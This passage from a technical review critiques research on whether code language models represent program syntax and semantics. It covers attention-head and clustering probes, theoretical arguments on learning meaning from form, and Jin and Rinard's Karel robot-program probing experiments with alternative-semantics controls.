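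Shen and colleagues also examined 50 of CuBERT's errors for each of several relations. In 45 of the 50 errors on Python calls, the attention head attended to a parenthesis instead of the argument. They took their trees from Python's own parser, which leaves out punctuation. In a Tree-sitter tree, the opening parenthesis is the first token of the argument list, so attending to it would be correct. The errors on `while` loops are more serious because in 48 of 50 cases, the head attended to another token in the condition instead of the body.

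When any token of the second element counts as correct, CuBERT's gap to the best baseline in Python shrinks from 10.2 points to 2.5. CodeSyntax also scores attention in only one direction. Vigneaux and colleagues note that in most of the syntactic heads known from BERT, a word attends to the word it depends on. If a code model has a head in which the loop body attends back to the condition, the benchmark does not count it.

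### Large weights on small vectors

Attention weights are also an incomplete record of what attention does. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, point out that a head's contribution to the vector of token i is

Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where α_ij is the attention weight and f(x_j) is a vector that the head computes from token j. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06. A token with a weight of only 0.2 but a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. This happens in CodeBERT, where the markers for the start and end of the input receive the highest average weights but contribute less than identifiers do.

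Saad and Sharma repeated Wan and colleagues' analysis using the lengths of these contributions instead of the weights. The best head's share of related pairs rose from 54.8 to 83.4 percent in the second layer and from 34.7 to 63.9 percent in the fifth, although it fell slightly in a few layers. These figures still measure only precision at a threshold of 0.3, so a high percentage could come from a small number of pairs. Anand and colleagues measure recall but ignore vector lengths. A study that measured recall and took the lengths into account would be more informative than either.

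A model can handle a type of token well while paying little attention to it. In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma, Fard and colleagues (2022) trained a BERT model from scratch on Java. The model paid very little attention to operators and access modifiers such as `public`, yet it predicted where they belonged with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.99. Sharma and colleagues note that modifiers are easy to predict because Java has few of them.

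### Clusters instead of a classifier

Anand and colleagues analyze the hidden states with DirectProbe, a clustering method that Zhou and Srikumar (2021) developed because a probe's accuracy depends on the choice of classifier and even on chance. In one of Zhou and Srikumar's tests, the accuracy of the same classifier varied by almost 8 percentage points between training runs.

DirectProbe starts by treating each labelled example as its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the merged cluster would overlap with a cluster that has a different label, until no more merges are possible. A cluster includes all the space between its points (their convex hull). If the method ends with one cluster for each label, a straight boundary can separate any two labels. If it ends with more, separating at least one label requires a curved or bent boundary.

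For example, a linear probe cannot predict the sign of x times y from the signs of x and y. The four combinations of signs form the corners of a square, with the positive products at two opposite corners and the negative products at the other two. DirectProbe can merge the positive corners into one cluster, but then it cannot merge the negative corners, because the two diagonals would cross. It ends with three clusters for two labels.

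The method measures accuracy by assigning each new example to the nearest cluster. It trains no weights, but it keeps the labelled examples, so it can still benefit from memorising them. Anand and colleagues don't report scores for untrained layers or bare token vectors, which would show how much memorisation matters.

A few unusual examples can inflate the number of clusters. In one of Zhou and Srikumar's experiments, RoBERTa-large produced 1,487 clusters for 17 parts of speech, although a linear classifier got all but about five of the 16,860 training examples right. Assigning examples to the nearest cluster can also give too low an accuracy. On tasks about pairs of words, it was 4 to 9 points less accurate than the best trained classifier, and all of Anand and colleagues' tasks are about pairs of tokens.

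### What the clusters show about code

The hardest of these tasks is to predict the number of links in the AST, from two to six, between a keyword and an identifier. This distance reflects the identifier's role. For example, `x` is two links from `if` in `if x:` and three in `if x == y:`. The five distances are equally common, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20. GraphCodeBERT's last layer reaches 0.79 at distance two but only 0.49 at six. From results like these, Anand and colleagues conclude that hidden states do not contain enough information to distinguish common syntactic structures.

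GraphCodeBERT does better on the other two tasks. It correctly classifies 86 percent of keyword-identifier pairs that are siblings, meaning they share a parent, and 75 percent of pairs that are not. It also recognises two kinds of data flow between variables with 94 and 93 percent accuracy, and the absence of data flow with 71 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 33 percent.

These figures come from the last layer, whereas *AST-Probe* got its best results from the middle layers. Anand and colleagues report other layers in their appendix. The table compares the fifth and last layers of three models on the distance task for keywords and identifiers. (UniXcoder is a code model that also received syntax trees during training.)

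| Model and layer | Clusters | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links | 6 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, fifth | 5 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CodeBERT, last | 7 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| GraphCodeBERT, fifth | 5 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| GraphCodeBERT, last | 7 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| UniXcoder, fifth | 7 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
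| UniXcoder, last | 9 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

All three models do better in the fifth layer at every distance, and UniXcoder's last layer is a very poor guide to what the model represents. The choice of layer also weakens the claim that models with billions of parameters encode much less syntax. The two-billion-parameter version of CodeT5+, a successor to CodeT5, recognises only 48 percent of the pairs of a keyword and another token that are not siblings in its last layer, compared with 84 percent in its tenth. But accuracy is lower at six links than at two in both layers of all three models, so the use of the last layer cannot be the only reason for the weak results on distant tokens.

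The evidence that the models have particular trouble with identifiers is weaker. In CodeBERT's fifth layer, accuracy for keywords and identifiers is only 1 to 11 points lower than for keywords and tokens of any kind. In the last layer of CodeGen, a decoder with 3.7 billion parameters, accuracy for keywords and identifiers is higher at four of the five distances. Such small and inconsistent differences do not suggest that the models fail to encode the relations between keywords and identifiers.

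Anand and colleagues also claim that hidden states encode syntax non-linearly, so simple probes are not enough to study them. They write that all models form significantly more clusters than there are labels, usually about twice as many, but their own results contradict this. In the main table for the distance task with identifiers, four of the eight models form exactly five clusters for the five distances, and so do CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT in their fifth layers.

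Some of the extra clusters are tiny. On the data-flow task, CodeBERT's last layer has four clusters for three labels, containing 1,208, 1,206, 1,185 and 1 pairs of tokens. A single pair is weak evidence that the encoding is non-linear. On the distance task, the extra clusters often contain hundreds of pairs when the second token can be of any kind, but even then one badly placed pair could stop two large clusters from merging.

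However, five clusters for five labels show only that straight boundaries fit the training examples, not that the model encodes distance linearly in a useful way. Such boundaries are easier to find when each hidden state contains more numbers, as is usually the case in larger models. The four models with five clusters in the main table are also the four largest. One of them, CodeRL, classifies only 46% of the new pairs at distance 6 correctly.

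### Trees that the clusters would miss

Some of the extra clusters may result from how Anand and colleagues combine the hidden states of two tokens. For siblings and data flow, they join the two hidden states end to end. A linear boundary then gives each pair of tokens a score of the form

s(i, j) = w · h_i + v · h_j + b

and separates the pairs with positive scores from those with negative ones. Now take a function that contains `if a:` and, further down, `if b:`, and call the two keywords if₁ and if₂. The pairs (if₁, a) and (if₂, b) are siblings, but (if₁, b) and (if₂, a) are not. Whatever the weights,

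s(if₁, a) + s(if₂, b) = s(if₁, b) + s(if₂, a)

because both sides contain the same four hidden states. To separate the siblings, the left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. If all four pairs are in the data, DirectProbe must therefore find more clusters than labels, even for a model that represents the tree perfectly. Anand and colleagues sampled pairs at random and do not report how often this happens.

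For tree distance, they subtract one hidden state from the other, which they justify with the squared-distance geometry that Coenen and colleagues found in BERT. But DirectProbe clusters the difference vectors, not their lengths. In an ideal version of that geometry, the difference vectors have length √2 for tokens two links apart and √3 for tokens three links apart. If these vectors point in all directions, they form a small sphere inside a larger one, and no straight boundary can separate the two. A structural probe could get every distance right by measuring only the length of each vector.

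Anand and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the hidden states with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep nearby points close together. Tokens grouped by type, so `def` was not close to the parentheses and colon that belong to it. The maps show what most affects the distances between hidden states, but not what else the hidden states contain. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares clustering with linear probing on image models and explains that a linear probe can use labels to divide data even where the points are spread too evenly for clustering to find groups. *AST-Probe* gives a reason to expect the same for syntax, since it works best when it discards most of the dimensions.

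### Do the positive and negative findings contradict each other?

Most of the measurements are compatible. *AST-Probe* can recover about 75 percent of a tree's constituents even if the best head in each layer covers only 40 percent of the relations, because a hidden state accumulates information from many heads over several layers. In `a*b+c`, for example, no head has to link `a` and `b` directly. One layer could pass information from `a` to `*`, and the next could pass it on to `b`. A probe on the hidden states could detect this indirect link, but an analysis of direct links would miss it.

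The conflict is in the conclusions. Anand and colleagues argue that because keywords do not attend to the expressions that belong to them, models cannot work out which path a program will take, and that this may be a fundamental limitation of transformers. Models with at most 3.7 billion parameters are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and they also assume that a weak signal in the measurements means poor performance. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar assumption on 32 models of English and found that the syntactic features extracted by probes did not predict how well the models did on tests of specific grammatical phenomena.

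Anand and colleagues' own results have the same problem, since larger and fine-tuned models often score lower on the study's measures but do better on coding benchmarks. The researchers suspect that these models rely on memorised code and shortcuts. It is equally possible that the measures miss how larger models represent syntax, and the study includes no experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations.

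Researchers could test the claim about identifiers more directly by training *AST-Probe* on the same functions and layers and scoring it separately on constituents that join a keyword to an identifier. If F1 on those constituents were close to the bare-embedding baseline, while other constituents of similar size scored much higher, the result would support Anand and colleagues. A small difference between the two groups of constituents would suggest that the gap they found comes mainly from their measures.

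## Does a model trained only on programs come to represent what they do when run?

Unlike parsing a program, working out what it does requires knowing what each operation means. The word `move` alone doesn't indicate whether a robot should advance one square or two. Researchers were already debating whether a language model could learn such meanings from text before anyone trained a probe to look for them in a code model.

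### Learning Java without ever running it

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as the characters in a file, and meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. For English, they define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something people can use e to communicate. For Java, e is a program and i is the function that maps its inputs to its outputs.

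Bender and Koller then imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and asking it to execute a program. They call this test ridiculous because the model has never been given information about how to execute code. They argue that a different type of model or longer training would not help, since the code itself does not contain that information.

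The argument depends on what the training data leave out. Real software comes with unit tests, which check code against an expected result. A line such as `assert add(2, 3) == 5` is text, but it also records an input and an output. Bender and Koller concede that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from unit tests. They add that the developer would have to equip the model to identify and interpret the tests, and that the model would then have partial grounding, a link to something beyond form.

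### What tests can teach in principle

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, ask how much an ideal learner could get from such tests. Their learner can ask an oracle whether any two expressions have the same value in any surrounding text, which is far more than a collection of real unit tests would reveal. It succeeds if it can convert every expression into a representation from which one can tell, without asking the oracle again, whether two expressions are equal:

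⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ ⟺ δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ)

Here ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of expression e in the surrounding text κ. The procedure μ builds the representations and can query the oracle. The procedure δ then compares them without querying it. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation. They liken μ(e) to a language model's representation of an expression, so δ plays much the same role as a probe.

Emulation is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in simple arithmetic. Merrill and colleagues call this property strong transparency. In their proof, μ takes an expression e, goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, and returns the position of the first one that is equal to e according to the oracle. If `4` comes first among the strings that equal four, then `4`, `2+2` and `1+3` all get the position of `4`, and δ only has to check whether two positions match.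 The search always ends because it eventually reaches e itself.

Most real code is not strongly transparent. In `x = 2; x + 6`, the value of `x` depends on the statement before it. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) points out that a weaker condition might also be enough for emulation, because the theorem doesn't prove that strong transparency is necessary.

A second theorem shows that emulation is impossible for some families of languages. One such family consists of Python-like languages that differ in the value of a constant `M`, which may be infinite. Their programs define a function `leq()` that returns whether some number n is less than `M`. Suppose the learner tests whether `leq()` equals `True` for various n up to 1,000, and it always does. `M` could then be infinite or 1,001. The learner gets the same results either way, so it builds the same representations,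 but for n = 5,000 the function returns `True` in one language and `False` in the other. So δ must be wrong about one of them. Testing larger numbers doesn't help, because `M` could still be either infinite or just above the largest n tested.

The proof assumes that `M` has an unlimited range of possible values and that a single error counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, a binary search can settle the matter quickly. About 20 questions are enough for n up to a million. They leave error-tolerant emulation to future work. The theorem therefore rules out perfect knowledge of some languages, which a human programmer with only the tests could not attain either. It leaves open whether a model can learn what the operations in an ordinary program do.

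### Half a million programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard first reported an experiment on this question in *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). Their 2024 version uses longer programs and a harder probing task, and the results below come from it unless the text mentions the earlier version.

The programs are in Karel, a teaching language from Stanford in which a robot moves around a grid. Jin and Rinard use eight-by-eight grids, which can contain obstacles and markers, and five operations. `move` advances the robot one square unless an obstacle is ahead, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` rotate it, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square. They drop Karel's loops and conditionals, so a program is a list of operations that the robot executes in order.

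The training data came from 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations, each run on five random grids. Each training example lists the five input grids and their output grids, square by square, followed by the program. The ten grids contain 640 squares, so the program is only a small part of the text. The 350-million-parameter decoder was trained to predict the next token over almost six passes through the data. It had no interpreter, and the text left out the states between each input grid and its output grid.

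Jin and Rinard then gave the model sets of input and output grids from new programs and had it write a program for each set, always taking the most probable next token. They counted a program as correct if it turned all five inputs into the right outputs, even if it differed from the program that produced the grids. By this standard, 92.4 percent of the model's programs were correct.

### One program, step by step

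Here is a corner of an invented grid, in which `^` is the robot facing north, `#` is an obstacle and `.` is an empty square:

```
.  .  .
#  .  .
^  .  #
```

The table traces a program of six operations on this grid. It gives the robot's position as the number of squares east and north of its starting point.

| Operation | Position | Direction | Obstacle ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (input) | (0, 0) | north | yes |
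| `move` | (0, 0) | north | yes |
| `turnRight` | (0, 0) | east | no |
| `move` | (1, 0) | east | yes |
| `putMarker` | (1, 0) | east | yes |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 0) | north | no |
| `move` | (1, 1) | north | no |

The first `move` has no effect because an obstacle blocks the robot. The model's input would include the starting grid and a final grid with the robot at (1, 1), facing north, and a marker at (1, 0). The probe has to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle is present after every operation. The program also runs on four other grids, where the robot may start facing a different direction or run into different obstacles, so a single hidden state has to provide information about five traces.

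When the model is about to write `turnRight`, Jin and Rinard pair its hidden state with the program state after `turnRight`. Their "current" state therefore depends on an operation the model has not yet written. This is a modest form of looking ahead, because the model has to choose that operation from the same hidden state.

### From hidden states to semantic content

Jin and Rinard average the model's hidden states over all layers to get one vector of 1,024 numbers for each token. This means they don't have to choose a layer, but averaging can blur information found in only a few layers, and it cannot show where in the model the information is. They train the probes on 100,000 traces and test them on traces from new programs.

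Semantic content combines the probe's accuracy on the three features into one score:

semantic content = (position × direction × obstacle)^(1/3)

For program states after a single operation, for example, the linear probe's accuracy is 85.0 percent on position, 46.7 on direction and 73.7 on obstacles. The geometric mean is 66.4, slightly less than the ordinary average of 68.5, because a low score on any one feature lowers it more. Guessing would also get some answers right, since there are only four directions and whether an obstacle lies ahead is a yes-or-no question. Always giving the more common answer would get at least half of the obstacle labels right.

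Over all program states, the semantic content at the end of training was 63.2 with a linear probe, 79.1 with one hidden layer and 82.3 with two. Most of the gap between the probes comes from how well they predict direction. After one operation, the linear probe predicts less than half of the directions correctly, while the two-layer probe predicts 89.1 percent correctly.

This pattern could also arise if probes with hidden layers do some of the tracing themselves. The robot's direction depends on its starting direction and the number of left and right turns, with four right turns leaving it unchanged. If the hidden states stored the starting direction and the turns separately, a linear probe could not combine them, but a probe with hidden layers might. The two-layer probe has 256 units in its first hidden layer and 1,024 in its second, for a total of more than half a million weights, about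 five times as many as *AST-Probe*. Jin and Rinard test this possibility by giving the operations an alternative semantics and training new probes on the same hidden states.

### Three phases of training

In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin describes three phases in the model's learning. At first, the model's output is repetitive and mostly unintelligible. Then it acquires syntax and writes programs that look like real solutions but don't work. In the last phase, its programs increasingly produce the required grids. Semantic content rises along with the share of correct programs, mainly during the second half of training.

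In the 2023 version, where the probe predicted only the robot's direction, semantic content started at 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. In a linear regression across training, semantic content accounted for almost 97 percent of the variation in the share of correct programs (R² = 0.968). Jin and Rinard conclude that, in their setting, learning to write correct programs is directly related to learning what programs mean.

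The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Any two abilities that improve during training will correlate across training steps, even if neither depends on the other. Successive snapshots of one model are also not independent observations. The 2024 version limits the regressions to the second half of training, which excludes the jump in both measures as the model moves from babbling to syntax but leaves few data points. In one of its experiments, the reported values of R² and p are consistent with regressions on only nine snapshots. Comparing several models after the same number of training steps would show whether those with higher semantic content write better programs.

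Jin and Rinard also argue that the model does more than imitate its training data, because it writes shorter programs. In the 2023 version, the random programs used to produce the grids averaged about 2.5 operations, and the model's programs averaged about 1.6. Random programs often contain steps that cancel out, such as `turnRight` followed by `turnLeft`, and the model tends to leave them out. The 2024 model also began to write shorter programs than the random ones as its accuracy improved.

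However, a model that perfectly imitated its training data could also write short programs. Suppose a program already produces the right output after three operations. It could stop there or continue with steps that cancel out, but only a small fraction of random continuations cancel out, so stopping is usually the most probable option. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that the short programs may be partly explained by the model always picking the most probable option. The result is still informative, because to stop at the right point, the model needs some way of recognising that the operations so far are enough.

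### Program states that the model has not yet reached

If a model plans ahead, its hidden states might also contain information about what the program will do later. The model always picks the most probable token, so its future operations are fixed, and a probe can be trained to predict the states they lead to. Jin and Rinard's two-layer probe scores 79.2 for the state one step ahead and 77.3 for the state two steps ahead.

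Many operations change little, so these scores need a baseline. In the trace above, `putMarker` leaves all three features as they were. A rule that repeats the current state scores 83.9 one step ahead and 75.6 two steps ahead. The probe does worse than this rule at one step and only 1.7 points better at two, which on its face is poor evidence for planning.

The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, though, because the rule starts from the true current state and the probe gets that state right only 82.3 percent of the time. If the probe's errors were unrelated to whether the state was about to change, repeating its prediction of the current state would score about 69 percent one step ahead (0.823 × 0.839), or 72 if every wrong prediction made before a change happened to match the new state. Two steps ahead, it would score at most 67. The actual scores are 7 and 10 points higher. This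 estimate is rough, since the probe may well make more errors where the state changes.

The 2023 version includes a better test, which considers only cases where a probe predicts the current direction correctly. In these cases, a linear probe correctly predicted the direction one step ahead 68.4 percent of the time and two steps ahead 61.0 percent of the time. The best possible rule for guessing the future direction from the true current one reached 62.2 and 40.7 percent. The hidden states must therefore contain something about the future beyond the current direction, unless the selected cases are unusually easy.

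The probe could predict a state two steps ahead even if the model hasn't planned that far. The output grids are part of the model's input, and they show where the robot will end up and which way it will face. When the program is nearly finished, a state two steps ahead may be the final state, and the probe could get it from a copy of the output grid. This matters most for the 2023 version, because its programs are very short. Scoring final and intermediate states separately would show how much of the result depends on this copying.

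In one experiment, Jin and Rinard replaced all the output grids with empty ones and fed the model the random programs from the test data, one operation at a time, instead of letting it write its own. The table gives the semantic content measured by the two-layer probe.

| Program state | Outputs shown, model's own program | Outputs hidden, random program |
|---|---|---|
| After the last operation the model has processed | – | 82.5 |
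| Current (one operation later) | 82.3 | 63.8 |
| One step ahead | 79.2 | 56.7 |
| Two steps ahead | 77.3 | 53.9 |

Without the output grids, the scores for program states that the text has not yet reached fall by more than 18 points. Jin and Rinard attribute this mainly to the hidden outputs, but the switch to random programs must also contribute, because the next operation in a random list is unpredictable. The experiment therefore does not establish whether the model represents a plan or a copy of the goal.

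The first row is the more important finding. The probe can still recover the state that results from the operations the model has processed so far, even though there is no output grid to copy it from and the model never saw empty output grids in training. However, the linear probe scores only 60.5 in that row, so the larger probe may again have computed part of the state itself.

### Recall or inference?

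The model could also have memorised the states. After the first two operations of a program, the robot is where a program with only those two operations would have left it. If the training data had included that shorter program with the same input, the model could have recalled its output grid instead of working out the state.

Jin and Rinard designed the data to prevent this. Training programs have at least six operations, so the training text never shows the result of running a shorter one. Test programs have one to ten. If the model relied on recall, the probes should do badly on the first five states of a trace and much better from the sixth on. The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of operations executed. The semantic content is calculated from the accuracies on the three features.

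| Operations executed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer probe, semantic content | 87.1 | 83.6 | 81.8 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 72.3 |
| Two-layer probe, position | 93.3 | 85.7 | 80.3 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 73.6 | 68.2 | 62.9 |
| Linear probe, direction | 46.7 | 47.9 | 49.8 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 51.7 |

The two-layer probe shows no jump at six operations. Its accuracy on position falls steadily, as it would if something were executing the program step by step and accumulating errors. The linear probe's accuracy on direction does jump, from 51.5 to 59.9, which Jin and Rinard take as a sign of some recall. Direction depends only on the starting direction and the turns, while position also depends on the obstacles, so the model is more likely to have seen the answer for direction in training. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model both recalls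 and infers.

The test convincingly rules out verbatim recall of short programs. The model could not have memorised all the long ones either, since the training data contain at most 4 percent of the about 12.2 million programs of six to ten operations. But long programs can reach the same states as short ones. For example, `turnRight` and `move` lead to the same state as a six-operation program that begins with them and then turns left, right, left and right. The model could therefore have learned regularities from long programs, such as subtracting left turns from right turns, and applied them to short ones. Whether this is a shortcut or part of the semantics is debatable, because computing the robot's direction only requires counting turns in a circle.

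### What the result means for the dispute

In the 2023 version of their paper, Jin and Rinard conclude that "meaning is learnable from form". They present the result as evidence against the arguments of Bender and Koller and of Merrill and colleagues, but the experiment does not directly address either argument.

Bender and Koller's imaginary model trains on code without sample inputs and outputs, whereas every program in the Karel data comes with five of each. By their definitions, these samples are partial grounding, so their main claim about pure code remains untested. A direct test would train the same model on Karel programs without the input and output grids. The model would probably fail to learn what the programs do, for the reason Bender and Koller give. If the programs are random lists of operations, swapping `turnLeft` and `turnRight` everywhere would produce equally likely training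 data, so the model could not learn which word means which.

The experiment is evidence against their condition that developers must equip a model to interpret unit tests. Jin and Rinard trained a standard transformer with the usual objective and gave it no indication that the grids were inputs and outputs. But they made the connection unusually easy to find, since the grids always appear in the same place and match the program. Tests on GitHub are scattered over many files and often cover only part of what the code does.

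Merrill and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not apply, because it requires infinitely many possible contexts and perfect answers. A Karel grid has only 64 squares with at most ten markers each, programs are short, and a probe that scores 82.3 is far from perfect. Their positive theorem does not predict the result either, because its learner can choose any query, whereas the model is trained on randomly generated examples, and real training algorithms don't search through all possible strings. The experiment adds evidence about how much an ordinary model learns from a limited number of examples, which neither theorem addresses.

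The more defensible claim is that a model can recover unseen intermediate states when its training data include the programs' initial and final states. *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (Jin, 2024) is worded closer to this claim. The thesis treats the states as hidden variables behind the training text and develops latent causal probing to study how models learn them.

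### A small world

The results say little about two of the five operations, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`, because these change none of the three features that the probe predicts. Semantic content would be the same if the model did not represent how many markers lie on each square. The model must handle markers somehow, because its programs have to reproduce the output grids, but the probes do not show whether it keeps a running count or plans the markers in some other way.

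Jin acknowledges that the language is very simple and the model relatively small. Rinard told MIT News that the experiments were not designed to test whether the model uses its internal representation of the grid to solve the task. The representation could be a by-product, but it improved as the programs did, so it would be surprising if the two were unrelated.

The method is also hard to extend to ordinary software. A Karel program without loops has exactly one state after each operation, so every token that names an operation has an obvious label. In a loop that runs a hundred times, the same line of code produces a hundred states, and the number of repetitions may depend on an input that does not appear in the text. Researchers would have to choose which of those states to use as the line's label before training a probe.

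## Could the probe have learned to run the programs itself?

Jin and Rinard's probes train on many correct program states, so they could have learned the rules of Karel from those examples. Suppose the model's hidden states contain only the starting grids and a list of the operations so far. A probe with enough capacity could still reach the right answer by applying the operations one by one from the robot's initial position. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis, under which the model only records the text and the probe does all the interpreting.

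A decoder's hidden states almost certainly carry some information about earlier operations, as the hypothesis requires, because the decoder attends to those operations when it predicts the next one. The probe would then have little left to compute, since the programs are short and finding the robot's direction, for example, only requires counting turns.

### Why random labels cannot test this

Jin and Rinard reject the obvious check, a control task in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels, because random labels ignore how a program is put together. If each program state were assigned a random direction, knowing that the last operation was `turnRight` would not help predict the label. A probe that had learned to execute programs perfectly would therefore fail, and so would a probe that only reads off a direction the model has already computed. Both explanations predict much higher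 accuracy on real labels than on random ones, so this difference cannot distinguish them.

Giving each operation a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words, would not show whether the probe can execute programs either. The probe could succeed by recognising the last operation and memorising five labels, without following the sequence. The control needs labels that can also be computed from the text step by step, but under rules that the model has never learned.

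### The same programs under new rules

Jin and Rinard get such labels by reassigning the meanings of the operations. They call the result an alternative semantics and try two of them:

| Operation in the text | Original meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turn right | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | move | turn left |
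| `putMarker` | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |

They rerun the programs the model has already written, from the same starting grids but under the new meanings, which gives every program a new trace. They then train a new probe to predict the program states in these traces from the hidden states the model computed while writing the programs. The model stays the same and never encounters the new meanings.

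Here is a program of five operations, run in an area without obstacles. The robot starts at (0, 0) facing north, and the coordinates give its distance in squares east and north of the start.

| Operation | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| (input) | (0, 0) north | (0, 0) north | (0, 0) north |
| `turnRight` | (0, 0) east | (0, 0) west | (0, 1) north |
| `move` | (1, 0) east | (−1, 0) west | (0, 1) west |
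| `putMarker` | (1, 0) east | (−1, 0) west | (0, 1) south |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 0) north | (−1, 0) north | (0, 1) west |
| `move` | (1, 1) north | (−1, 1) north | (0, 1) south |

The flipped path is the mirror image of the original unless an obstacle breaks the symmetry. For example, an obstacle at (−1, 0) would block the flipped robot's first move, and the robot would end at (0, 1). The adversarial path has no such simple relation to the original.

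A probe that executes a record of the text would have to learn five different meanings under the new rules, which should be about as easy as learning the first five. A probe that reads the robot's state from the model would have a harder task, because that state is wrong under the new rules. Jin and Rinard therefore expect equal scores under both sets of rules if the syntactic record hypothesis is true, and lower scores under the new rules if it is false.

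For the comparison to be fair, they require that an alternative semantics only reassign existing meanings, without adding new ones such as a diagonal jump of three squares. It also must not change how operations combine into a program. Otherwise the new language might be harder to execute for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Most of the accuracy survives

The table gives the semantic content for the current state at the end of training.

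| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe does worse under the new rules, and worst under the adversarial ones. Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis on this basis. But the probe with one hidden layer keeps 97 percent of its score under the flip semantics and 84 percent under the adversarial semantics, although the model has never seen a program behave in either way. So only the drops, of about 2 and 12 points, can count as evidence about what the model has learned, and the original score of 79.1 does not mean that the model represents 79 percent of the program state.

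The adversarial scores also show that the hidden states contain a record of the operations. `putMarker` and `pickMarker` leave the robot's position and direction unchanged under the original rules, but turn it in opposite directions under the adversarial ones. A probe given only the original position and direction could not determine which way the robot had turned. The two-layer probe scores 23 points higher than the linear probe on the adversarial labels, so it has probably learned to execute much of this new language from the record. It could have learned to execute the original language in the same way.

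Jin and Rinard also ran regressions across the second half of training to test whether the drops are related to the model's ability to write programs. Under the flip semantics, the drop for the current state grows as the model's programs improve, and the relationship is statistically significant for all three probes. Under the adversarial semantics, it is significant for the two smaller probes but not for the two-layer probe (R² = 0.25, p = 0.17). The study trained only one model, so the regressions don't show how much the drop would vary between models.

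Early training provides a check on the method. About a fifth of the way through, the model writes nine `pickMarker` operations for every set of grids. The difference between the original and flip scores correctly stays close to zero in this period, even though probes score well because there is so little to learn. Those high scores alone could make it seem that the model already represents what its programs do.

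### What a probe can translate

The drop can be too small if the new probe works out the new state from the old one, and even a model that represents every program state perfectly could then show almost no drop. Working out the new state is often easy under the flip semantics, because the probe only has to reflect the robot's path. Jin and Rinard make the same point when they explain why the flip scores are higher than the adversarial ones.

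Some probes can do the translation more easily than others. A robot that now faces east would face west under the flip semantics if it started facing north, but would still face east if it started facing east. The probe therefore has to combine the current direction with the starting direction, which a linear probe cannot do in general. This may be why the linear probe loses 5.9 points under the flip semantics and the two-layer probe loses only 1.7.

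The size of the drop therefore depends on the probe as much as on the model. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that an ideal probe would score 100 under any rules, because the input grids and the operations determine the states. Jin and Rinard say their method justifies larger probes because it subtracts what the probe can learn by itself. The method does subtract this, but it also subtracts whatever the larger probe can translate.

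### When the new labels are harder

The opposite error is more serious, because it could produce a drop even if the model had kept only a record. Two of the five operations change the robot's direction under the original rules, compared with four under the adversarial rules. Suppose a probe has access to the robot's direction but no information about the next operation, and all five operations are equally likely. Under the original rules, its best prediction is that the direction stays the same, which is right 60 percent of the time. Under the adversarial rules, its best prediction is a turn to one side, which is right only 40 percent of the time.

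In the experiment with hidden output grids, the two-layer probe's score for the state after the last operation the model has processed is 82.5 under the original rules and 77.7 under the adversarial ones, a drop of 4.8. For the state one operation later, the scores are 63.8 and 51.3, a drop of 12.5. The programs are random, so neither the model nor the probe can predict the next operation, and the additional drop of 7.7 points probably comes from the labels. A fall in direction accuracy from 60 to 40 percent would by itself lower a geometric mean of the accuracies on three features by 13 percent, or about 8 points here.

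A similar pattern appears when the model writes its own programs:

| Two-layer probe | Two steps back | One step back | Current | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop under flip | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Drop under adversarial | 2.3 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 11.6 |

The adversarial drop is five times as large two steps ahead as two steps back, whereas the flip drop hardly changes. The flip semantics keeps the number of turning operations the same, so its labels are about as predictable as the original ones. The adversarial labels get harder to predict as they depend more on operations that the model has not yet written.

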